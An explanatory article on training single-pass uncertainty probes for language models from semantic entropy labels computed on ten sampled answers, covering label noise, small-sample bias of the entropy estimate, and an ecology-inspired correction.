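# Training single-pass uncertainty probes on sampled answers: label noise and cost

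## Why a probe that needs no sampling is trained on sampled answers

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its answers usually read as smoothly when it has no information about a question as when it has seen the question many times in training. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a score meant to distinguish these two cases. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest use of such a score, in which a system returns an answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise replies that it does not know.

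Some methods estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. This works fairly well, but it multiplies the computation needed for every query. A single-pass uncertainty probe avoids the extra computation. It is a small classifier that predicts how much repeated answers would have disagreed, using numbers from inside the model as it processes the question once. Training the classifier still requires sampling, because its labels are computed from repeated answers.

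### Why repeated answers disagree

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation is mostly statistical. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date cannot infer it from a pattern, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Later training does not remove the guessing, because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing has the higher expected score. Guessing was still common among leading models in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra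 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55% on a measure of how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

A model in this position spreads its probability over many dates, and each run draws one of them. Raising a setting called temperature makes the answers more varied. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) uses "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. In its example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the KRAS G12C mutation, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

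Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, measured the effect in OPT, a model family from 2022. The largest version they used gave an average of 3.89 distinct meanings across ten answers to a trivia question when it got the question wrong, and 1.89 when it got it right. The gap was much narrower (1.77 against 1.27) on a second dataset, where the model had a supporting passage to read.

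### From the probability of a wording to the entropy of a meaning

The model already computes a probability for every token it might write next, so sampling can seem unnecessary at first. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. One could then use the probabilities of whole answers to compute an entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

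These probabilities are for specific wordings, which is a problem when several wordings mean the same thing. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now puts 90% of its probability on one city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33. Long answers also look improbable whatever they mean, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below one.

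Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, repairs the first problem by adding before measuring. Put all possible answers with one meaning into a group C, and let p(C) be the sum of their probabilities. Then

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C),

where the sum runs over the meaning groups. H is zero if everything the model might answer means the same thing, and it grows as probability spreads over more meanings, or more evenly over the same ones.

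Nobody can compute H exactly, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. In practice one samples some answers, has an entailment model (a model that judges whether one text implies another) sort them into groups, and estimates the group probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues did the last step with token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues added a cruder variant, discrete semantic entropy, which ignores token probabilities and counts:

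p(C) = (number of sampled answers in group C) / N,

where N is the total number of samples. They wanted it for GPT-4, which did not expose its output probabilities when they ran their experiments, and found that it performed about as well as the full version.

Suppose ten answers to the sotorasib question come back like this:

| Meaning | Answers | p(C) | −p(C) ln p(C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
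| KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| KRAS G12V | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The discrete semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). With ten samples, it can range from 0 to ln 10, about 2.30. The single answer in the last group contributes almost as much as the seven in the first, so the estimate depends heavily on meanings that appear once or twice.

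*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) correctly describes p(C) as the fraction of answers in the group, but its formula contains a misprint. It divides by K, which the paper defines as the number of groups. In the example, this gives "probabilities" of 7/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of −1.34, which is impossible. More recent papers print the correct division. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by the number of samples, then divides H by the logarithm of that number so that results with different sample counts share a scale from 0 to 1. The example would score 0.35 on this scale.

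### How closely disagreement tracks error

The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 at picking out wrong answers across 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers, an AUROC of 0.79 means that the wrong answer has the higher entropy in about 7,900 of the 10,000 pairs. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long superseded.

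Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated cases in which a model's main answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these cases, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores were almost inevitable because they selected the cases for agreement. Their more important finding is that, across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. Disagreement between samples can therefore reveal a smaller share of the mistakes larger models make, at least in these two families.

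Ding (2026) finds similar evidence in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on hard science and mathematics questions. Agreement among 50 answers correlated with a correct majority in every condition, but weakly (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). The most consistent model, GPT-4.1, was the worst case. On the science questions, which are multiple choice, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong.

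A label built from disagreement therefore measures how much a model's answers vary, which overlaps with how wrong they are but is not the same. A probe that reproduced such labels perfectly would also miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

### Reading the spread from a hidden state

The model represents each token of the text as a long vector of numbers. In the standard account, given by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, each layer in turn adds something to the vector, and a last step converts the final version into probabilities for the next token. The hidden state is this vector at one layer for one token.

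A probe is a small model that somebody trains to predict a property from a hidden state. It is usually a logistic regression, which computes

score = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a common size in smaller models, training has to set 4,097 values.

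There is a decent reason to expect this to work for uncertainty. The model, the question and the sampling settings fix the distribution over answers before anyone draws a sample. Sampling estimates that distribution from the answers drawn, but the hidden state is part of the computation that produces it, so a probe may well be able to read some information about the spread there. The hidden state may even show uncertainty that the samples miss. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result while the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. That is weak evidence, since it is one illustration from a model with half a billion parameters.

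A single answer cannot supply the training label. One draw of "KRAS G12C" looks the same whether the model would give that answer ten times in ten or four times in ten. Training a probe to recognize a spread-out distribution from the model's internal activations therefore requires sampling several answers to each training question to find out which questions have one.

Training on repeated samples is older than semantic entropy. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and checked each against the answer key. A question with 20 correct and 10 incorrect answers entered the training set 30 times, with 20 copies marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", which approximates a label of two thirds. They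 added an output for this prediction and fine-tuned the entire model with it, which takes much more compute than fitting a probe. After training on trivia alone, their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

Farquhar and colleagues used a simpler version as a baseline, a logistic regression on the final hidden state trained to predict whether the model had answered correctly. This accuracy probe also did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Both methods need an answer key, which semantic entropy does not because it only compares a model's answers with each other. Kossen and colleagues combined probing with semantic entropy in the semantic entropy probe, a logistic regression that predicts whether a question's sampled semantic entropy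 is high or low.

The training procedure has two phases that require very different amounts of computation. In the offline phase, the model first answers each training question once, taking the most probable token at every step, and the developer stores a hidden state from that pass. The model then answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1. An entailment model groups these ten answers, and the developer computes an entropy from the group sizes and uses a threshold to label it "high" or "low". The stored hidden state and this label make one training example. Each question takes eleven generated answers, so 2,000 questions would take 22,000.

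The probe doesn't need the ten answers in deployment. The model processes a user's question once, and the probe computes a score from one hidden state. That state can come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling takes five to ten times as much computation per query as ordinary generation, while the probe takes almost none.

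This method is still in use. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) thresholds discrete semantic entropy to label hidden states from a model that has just read web search results. It takes these states from early, middle and late layers to test at which depth a probe can recover the uncertainty. *KA2L* (2026) uses much the same method to train a classifier that sorts questions into known and unknown.

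### Where error can enter a label

Label noise is the difference between the label a question received and the label exact measurement would have given it. In the sotorasib example, every step of the offline phase could introduce label noise.

Entropy estimates from few samples are noisy. If the true probabilities of the three meanings are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, ten samples may not split 7/2/1. A split of 8/1/1 gives an estimate of 0.64 nats, and 6/3/1 gives 0.90. In about 35% of such sets of ten (0.9 to the tenth power), the rarest meaning never appears, so the estimate cannot include it.

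The grouping can go wrong even if the sample is representative. If the entailment model puts one oddly worded G12C answer in its own group, the split becomes 6/2/1/1 and the entropy rises to 1.09. If it merges the two wrong mutations, the entropy drops to 0.61. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case of needless splitting, in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method treated the difference as uncertainty.

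Temperature also causes trouble, because no setting is simply correct. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1. If the three answers differ only in one token, halving the temperature from 1 squares their probabilities and rescales them, to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The exact entropy then falls from 0.80 nats to 0.35. Each value is correct for its own distribution, so whoever makes the labels has to decide which one the probe should learn.

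The final step, applying the threshold, can magnify any error from the earlier steps. With a cut at 0.75 nats, the 7/2/1 sample is labeled "high" and the 8/1/1 sample "low", so changing one answer out of ten gives the probe the opposite label for the same hidden state.

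## The case for sampling once and training on the result

The main reason to train a probe on sampled answers is to save compute. A developer samples answers to a couple of thousand questions once, instead of sampling for every user query. The labels need no answer key, and the probe can still learn something useful if some of them are wrong, because logistic regression fits a single set of weights to all the labels and random errors partly cancel.

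Kossen and colleagues published the founding study in 2024, and most later work copies its method. They tested it on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, which are now old, so their results show that the method can work but not how well it works on current models.

### The original recipe

The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), NQ Open (questions people typed into Google), SQuAD (questions written about Wikipedia passages) and BioASQ (biomedicine). The prompts included no supporting passage, so the models had to answer from memory. In the short setting, the prompt contained five worked examples and an instruction to answer "as briefly as possible", and the answers averaged about 15 characters. In the long setting, the instruction was to answer in one complete sentence, and the answers were about 100 characters long.

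Each question then went through the offline phase, with these settings:

1. The first answer comes from greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token). The developer stores its hidden states at two positions: the last token of the question and the last token of the answer.
2. The model gives the ten further answers at temperature 1, and two more settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-K 50 keeps the 50 most probable candidates for each token, and top-p 0.9 keeps the most probable candidates that together reach 90% of the probability.
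3. The entailment model takes the ten answers in order and puts an answer into an existing group if that answer and a member of the group imply each other. Otherwise the answer starts a new group. DeBERTa-Large, a fairly small language-understanding model, did this for short answers, and GPT-3.5 did it for long ones.
4. The cut between "high" and "low" is the one that leaves the two sets of entropies as compact as possible.
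5. Kossen and colleagues trained the logistic regression on 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones.

The top-p setting can change a label. If the three mutations in the sotorasib example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, differ in a single token, top-p 0.9 removes the third because the first two already reach 90%. The model then never gives the third mutation, however many answers the developer draws, and the exact entropy falls from 0.80 nats to 0.53. Kossen and colleagues describe their top-p and top-K values only as defaults.

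The probe is also larger than the term "logistic regression" suggests. For the main comparisons, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five neighboring layers, which in Llama-2-7B gives 20,480 input numbers, about ten for every training question. A model with that many free weights can fit its training set perfectly and learn nothing that applies to new questions, so the result depends on regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small. They used the default regularization setting in scikit-learn, a standard software library.

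### How well the probes predicted their labels

The probes predicted the high or low label from the hidden state at the last answer token with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Later layers generally worked better. Probes using the last question token did only slightly worse, so a system could decline to answer before generating anything.

The probes also worked for long answers, but the best layers for these were more often in the middle of the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly prepare the next token, which in a full sentence often depends more on grammar than on the fact in question.

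Probes on Llama-2-7B scored very high on BioASQ even in early layers, where one would not expect the model to have retrieved many facts yet. Kossen and colleagues point out that a probe can score well on this dataset merely by recognizing yes-no questions, which are common in BioASQ and tend to have low entropy because their answers can have only a few meanings. A weaker form of this shortcut could exist in the other datasets, since a question asking for a year presumably allows more distinct wrong answers than one asking for a continent.

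One experiment tested whether the probe tracks the model's uncertainty rather than surface features. It used Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, with a passage containing the answer placed before each question. Adding the passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered sampled entropy from 1.84 to 0.50 nats, roughly the difference between six equally likely meanings and fewer than two. Without the passage, most of the probe's scores were around a 0.9 probability of high entropy. With it, the scores shifted clearly downward, even though the probe had never seen a passage in training.

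This is probably the best evidence in the study, because the questions stay the same and only the model's information changes. But the experiment did not include irrelevant passages, so some of the drop could come from the extra text itself. The starting accuracy of 26% is also odd, because Kossen and colleagues list 64.8% for the same model on TriviaQA in their ordinary short-answer setting and do not explain the difference.

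### Detecting wrong answers

Predicting the label is useful only if the label helps to find errors, so the natural comparison is with the accuracy probe. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two probes performed about equally. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference ranged from 2.0 points of AUROC (hundredths) in favor of the accuracy probe to 2.8 in favor of the entropy probe. This is a decent result for the entropy probe, which is trained without an answer key.

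The entropy probe did clearly better on unfamiliar tasks. Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. The entropy probe led by 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama-2-7B and 6.2 for Llama-3-70B. For Llama-2-70B, it led by 7.9 points in one answer format and 2.2 in the other. Kossen and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this comparison is closer to real use because users rarely ask questions that resemble the training set.

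Training on one dataset may exaggerate the lead, though. An accuracy probe trained only on trivia can learn patterns specific to trivia, and a mixture of datasets would make this harder. For the layer-by-layer comparison on Llama-2-7B, the main text describes training on one dataset, but the caption describes training on all but one.

Neither probe matched sampling at test time. Two studies from 2026 give an idea of the gap in newer models. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied systems that decline to answer when the estimated risk is too high. They used four open models with three to eight billion parameters and tested each probe on the dataset that supplied its training questions. Averaged over the models, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was:

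| Dataset | Sampled entropy | Entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA (open-ended medical questions) | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The averages hide large differences between models. For Gemma 3 4B, the entropy probe did about as well as sampling on TriviaQA and BioASQ. For Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, it scored 0.539, barely above chance, while sampling scored 0.772. Each of these figures comes from about 150 test questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

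The accuracy probe led on two of the three datasets, which is less favorable to entropy labels than the near tie of 2024. Phillips and colleagues did not test the claim about unfamiliar tasks, so their result does not contradict it. But the result suggests that a developer who has an answer key and expects users to ask similar questions should probably use the key.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included an entropy probe as a baseline for agents, meaning models that work in several steps and call tools such as a search engine. On 1,024 test questions per setting, the probe scored lower than sampled entropy every time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it scored 0.690 against 0.753 with one Qwen model and 0.788 against 0.830 with another. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-no reasoning questions, it scored 0.670 against 0.692.

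Token entropy beat the probe in both HotpotQA settings, scoring 0.713 and 0.798. It is the average spread of the model's next-token probabilities during one run, so it needs neither sampling nor training. The probe had only 512 training questions here, a quarter of the original number, and a larger set might have reversed the order. Still, the result is a reason to check that the probe beats token entropy before committing to offline sampling.

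### Why entropy might be easier to read than correctness

Kossen and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the source of the labels. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world and on an answer key, which can be outdated or incomplete. The model may process two questions in nearly the same way but get one right and the other wrong. Semantic entropy depends only on the model and the sampling settings, so it should be easier to predict from a hidden state.

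If entropy is easier to read than correctness, probes should predict entropy labels better than accuracy probes predict correctness, even on familiar data. This was true for all four models compared in the short setting. AUROC suits the comparison because it does not depend on how common each label is.

They also offer a different explanation. The accuracy probe may learn which subjects a model is good at within one dataset, such as sports but not chemistry, and this doesn't help on a dataset with other subjects. An entropy probe might instead detect a more general state, such as the model's failure to retrieve the relevant facts.

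The evidence supports the claim that entropy is easier to predict, but it does not establish why. Yes-no questions show that entropy can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. Even though the model determines the entropy, a linear probe may not be able to recover it from one hidden state. Entropy also depends on later computation, while the model generates each answer, so a hidden state at the end of the question may contain only part of the information needed to predict it.

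A probe can predict its training label well even when that label is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) trained entropy probes for three small programming models. The probes predicted their own labels with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.89, comparable to the original results, but their scores correlated only weakly to moderately with whether the program passed its tests (coefficients from −0.20 to −0.48). When they had the models rewrite programs that the probe marked as uncertain, the share of correct programs fell in five of six configurations, and rewriting often replaced a working program with a broken one. The models are tiny by current standards, and one of the two benchmarks had only 31 evaluation problems, but the share of correct programs also fell on the larger benchmark for two of the three models.

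### Training without an answer key

The strongest practical argument for entropy labels may be that they require only questions. Expert answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, and many real user queries have no reference answer. Kossen and colleagues suggest training on questions written by another model, or on ordinary text from a model's training data. That would allow much larger training sets, which they expect to narrow the gap between probes and sampling. They did not try this and took all their questions from established datasets, although training the entropy probes did not require the datasets' answers.

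*KA2L* comes closer to using this advantage. It uses a probe for active learning, which means choosing the examples most worth labeling. Once the probe has sorted a large pool of questions, people only need to supply answers for the unknown ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on a medical dataset, fine-tuning on 5,000 questions from the unknown group scored 29.96 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answers. Fine-tuning on 5,000 randomly chosen questions scored 26.67, and using the full mixed set of 10,000 scored 30.14. The probe therefore cut the number of answers needed by about half, with almost no drop in score. Probe errors matter less here than when catching individual errors, because a few misclassified questions hardly affect a training set of thousands.

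### What later studies kept and what they changed

The table compares the settings used to produce the labels. It also includes two studies that use entropy probes but propose other training targets. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) use an entropy probe as a baseline in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, and *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes using such probes to choose a layer.

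| Study | Purpose | Answers per question | Temperature | Grouping | Cut between high and low | Training questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kossen and colleagues | Error detection | 10 | 1 | Mutual entailment, DeBERTa-Large or GPT-3.5 | Most compact split | 2,000 short, 1,000 long |
| Phillips and colleagues | Declining to answer | 10 | 1 | Mutual entailment, DeBERTa | Median | 700 |
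| *KA2L* | Active learning | 10 | Above 0.1, value not stated | Mutual entailment, DeBERTa | Least squares | 10,000, including validation and test |
| Shi and colleagues | Agents | 10 full runs | Not stated | By meaning, tool not stated | Not stated | 512 |
| *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* | Agents with web search | 20 full runs | Not stated | By meaning, after removing differences in format | Not stated | Not stated |
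| Rakasi and colleagues | Code | Not stated | Not stated | By program behavior | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cao and colleagues | Baseline | 16 | – | Entailment, with a looser rule | Most compact split | About 7,000 |
| *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* | Choosing a layer | – | – | – | High or low, method not given | – |

Because of the gaps in the table, nobody could reproduce the labels of the agent or code studies from the published settings. Changing the temperature alone can move a question across the cutoff.

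Studies that depart from the recipe usually have a good reason related to the task. Programs with similar text can behave differently, and the reverse is also true, so comparing their text would produce bad groups. Rakasi and colleagues instead grouped programs by what they do, using symbolic execution, which traces a program's possible paths without fixing its inputs. They also weighted the groups by token probabilities, whereas the original method counts answers.

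The argument that the hidden state contains what determines the entropy is weaker for agents. For a trivia question, all ten answers continue from the same text, so the hidden state at the end of the question comes before every one of them. An agent, however, may search for different things in different runs. Shi and colleagues evaluate the answer from one greedy run of up to six steps and compute entropy from ten other runs, so a hidden state from late in the greedy run can reflect search results that never appeared in those ten runs. This mismatch may be part of why the probe did poorly in the agent setting.

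The studies also define "high" entropy differently. Phillips and colleagues cut at the median, which labels about half of the training questions high whether the model is mostly certain or mostly guessing. *KA2L* chooses the cut that minimizes the squared distance between each entropy and its label of 0 or 1. An entropy above 0.5 is always closer to 1 than to 0, so this rule, though described as dynamic, gives a cut of about 0.5 nats for any dataset. With ten sampled answers, a question then just qualifies as unknown if eight answers agree and the other two share a different answer.

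### Which settings have evidence behind them

Researchers have mostly tested the probe's settings and copied the label's. The choice of layer has the most support. Kossen and colleagues compared all layers, *KA2L* repeats the comparison for nine models, and Phillips and colleagues chose a layer by cross-validation (repeatedly holding back part of the training set to test on). Kossen and colleagues also compared the two token positions.

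In *KA2L*, a small neural network beat the linear probe on TriviaQA for all nine models, by 0.02 to 0.07 AUROC. This advantage may be slightly overstated, because the network used the layer that gave the best test results.

The choice of cut has been tested only modestly. Kossen and colleagues found that a median cut, which splits the questions into equal halves, worked almost as well as their own rule. In *KA2L*, moving the cut by up to 0.2 nats lowered the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.885 to 0.854 at worst, and on two other datasets by about 0.01 at most.

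There is much less evidence to guide the choice of temperature and number of answers. Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers, following earlier work on semantic entropy, and did not report results for any other number. Cao and colleagues compared 2, 4, 8 and 16 extra answers and found that most methods improved with more, but they tested scores computed from samples at query time, not labels for a probe. Kossen and colleagues also kept the temperature at 1 and used different entailment models for short and long answers, without testing how either choice affected the probe.

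Training sets range from 512 to 10,000 questions, and the founding study includes no curve showing where more questions stop helping. Model size is another gap, since the 2026 studies of selective prediction, active learning, agents and code all used open models with at most nine billion parameters. A probe needs access to hidden states, so the companies that run the strongest closed models could repeat the experiment on them, but outside researchers cannot.

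The original results also depend on the sampled labels. Kossen and colleagues both trained and tested the probes on labels computed from ten sampled answers per question, and they call the sampled entropy "ground truth". An AUROC of 0.8 against such labels could mean that the probe is mediocre, or that the probe is good and some of the test labels are wrong. They don't report drawing a second set of ten answers for the same questions, which would have shown how many labels change by chance.

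## The case that ten samples give biased labels

Discrete semantic entropy computed from ten answers is too low on average, because the formula gives probability zero to every meaning missing from those answers. The defense of ten-sample labels relies on their errors being random, so that they partly cancel when a developer fits a probe to thousands of questions. This bias doesn't cancel, and adding training questions doesn't help, because their labels are also too low on average. The bias also differs between questions, and it can be large when a model's guesses are spread over many rare answers, which is a situation the probe is supposed to recognize.

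### Why the estimate is too low

Let p be the true probability of a meaning and q its share of the sampled answers. On average, q equals p. But the function −q ln q is concave, so random errors in q lower the function's average, even if the errors are equally likely in both directions.

A Taylor expansion of −q ln q around p gives the size of the effect. The linear term averages to zero, and the next term is −(q − p)²/(2p). With N answers, the average of (q − p)² is p(1 − p)/N, so each meaning lowers the average estimate by (1 − p)/(2N). Adding this up over S meanings gives

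bias ≈ −(S − 1)/(2N).

For the three sotorasib mutations and ten answers, the approximate bias is −0.10 nats. An exact calculation with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives an average estimate of 0.69 nats, compared with a true entropy of 0.80, so the approximation is fairly close here. Doubling the number of answers would roughly halve the bias.

Individual estimates can be far from the average. Suppose a model's answers to a question have two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The true entropy is 0.325 nats, but 35% of the time all ten answers agree and the estimate is 0, the same as for a question whose answers always have one meaning. Over all possible samples, the estimate averages 0.267, a bias of −0.058, and its standard deviation is 0.21, so chance variation is a much bigger problem than bias for this question.

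If the model still gives its main answer 90% of the time but spreads the other 10% evenly over a hundred different wrong answers, the true entropy rises to 0.79 nats. The average ten-sample estimate rises only from 0.27 to 0.32, and all ten answers still agree 35% of the time. Ten samples therefore give the two questions nearly the same label on average, although the second has more than twice the entropy.

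The approximation also fails here. With 101 meanings, it predicts a bias of −5 nats, several times the entropy itself, while the actual bias is −0.47. It works only if each meaning is likely enough to appear several times in the sample. It also requires knowing S, the number of possible meanings, which can't be determined from a sample that misses some of them. Adding (S − 1)/(2N) to every label is therefore not a safe way to correct the bias.

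### Ten answers compared with a hundred

The main empirical evidence comes from *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* by McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025). They tested five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, BioASQ and POTATO. They built POTATO, a set of 131 questions designed to have more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. The models answered in one sentence at temperature 1.

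Nobody knows the true entropy of a real model's answers, so they used an estimate from 100 answers as the reference and measured the squared error of estimates from ten. The table shows the results for one model and the average over all five. "Corrected" refers to their own estimator.

| Dataset | Gemma-3-12B, usual | Gemma-3-12B, corrected | Five models, usual | Five models, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
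| HotpotQA | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 0.35 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 0.77 |

A squared error of 1.79 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3 nats, which is very large for an estimate that cannot exceed 2.30. The correction lowers the typical error to about 0.8 nats, which is still large. The corrected estimate had the smallest error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Squared error includes chance variation as well as bias, but McCabe and colleagues also compared the estimates' average values and found that the usual estimate was too low at typical sample sizes.

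The reference is computed with the same kind of formula, so it is probably too low as well, and the true errors could be larger than those in the table. The reference could also be too high. If the entailment model puts two wordings of one meaning into separate groups, a hundred answers will contain more of these false groups than ten, and part of the measured shortfall will be meanings that do not exist. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that needless splitting can raise an entropy estimate, but they kept the grouping method fixed in this experiment.

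They also sampled with no top-p or top-K limit, unlike the original probe recipe. Such limits remove some rare meanings, so the bias in labels made with the original recipe is probably smaller than these figures, at least when the labels are treated as estimates of uncertainty under those limits.

McCabe and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect ten answers to miss some meanings. If the probabilities of the meanings follow a Zipf distribution, the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With S meanings, the rarest has probability 1/(S·h), where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/S, so its expected number of appearances in ten answers is below one when S exceeds four. On average, ten answers miss one meaning out of five, or about half a meaning out of four. The Zipf distribution is an assumption borrowed from work on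 words and animal species, but five meanings is not many for a question that a model cannot answer.

### How the correction works

Ecologists have long had the same problem. A biologist who catches ten insects wants to know how many species are in the forest, including those not in the net. McCabe and colleagues combine two ecological methods with a measure of how similar the answers are. For the sotorasib sample, which split 7/2/1, the calculation goes as follows:

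1. Count the meanings that appear exactly once. There is one, KRAS G12V. The Good-Turing method estimates the share of probability covered by the sample as 1 minus this count divided by N, here 0.9. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 3.33.
2. Compute a second count from the entailment model's probabilities. Treat the answers as points in a network, and link each pair with a weight equal to the average probability that one answer implies the other. The eigenvalues λ of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix describing how tightly the points are connected, give the count Σ max(0, 1 − λ). Fully separate groups of interchangeable answers add one each, and partial overlap between groups gives a fractional count.
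3. Take the larger of the two counts. If every answer has a different meaning, Good-Turing requires dividing by zero, and the second count is used alone.
4. Divide the number of observed meanings by the chosen count and multiply each observed share by the result. If the second count is below 3.33, the shares become 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, which leaves 0.10 for unseen meanings.
5. Divide each term −p ln p by 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that a meaning with probability p appears at least once in N answers. This is the Chao-Shen adjustment. For the rarest mutation the chance is 0.61, so its contribution rises from 0.217 to 0.355. The extra weight stands in for similarly rare meanings that the sample missed.

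The correction raises the entropy estimate from 0.80 to 1.00 nats. If all ten answers had different meanings and the second count were ten, it would raise the estimate from 2.30 to 3.54 nats, so corrected estimates can exceed ln 10, the maximum for an uncorrected estimate from ten samples.

Good-Turing estimates the share of *probability* that the sample covers, but Step 1 divides by this estimate as if it were the share of *meanings* covered. Unseen meanings are usually rarer than seen ones, so the resulting count is probably still too low.

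The two-meaning example shows what the correction costs. The table lists the possible outcomes for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, using Good-Turing coverage and the Chao-Shen adjustment without the network count:

| Answers with the rarer meaning | Chance | Usual estimate | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.325 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.611 | 0.621 |
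| Average over all outcomes | | 0.267 | 0.352 |

The true value is 0.325, so the correction roughly halves the bias and makes it positive. But the average squared error rises from 0.049 to 0.068 because the corrected values vary more. The correction also does nothing for the 35% of samples in which all ten answers agree. In those samples, the group sizes show no sign of a second meaning, so no formula that uses only those sizes can distinguish a certain model from an uncertain one.

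McCabe and colleagues found a related failure in their own data. For three POTATO questions, Gemma-3-12B gave only two meanings in 100 answers, and the reference entropy was below 0.05 nats. Both meanings happened to appear in the first ten answers, and the corrected estimate was about ten times too high. These three cases alone made the correction look too high on average for that model when McCabe and colleagues compared estimates as ratios. The corrected estimate still had a lower squared error than the usual estimate on the same dataset.

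### Why token probabilities do not remove the bias

McCabe and colleagues found that the original version of semantic entropy was also too low, by nearly the same amount, even though it uses token probabilities. On average, the two methods assigned almost identical probabilities to the meanings.

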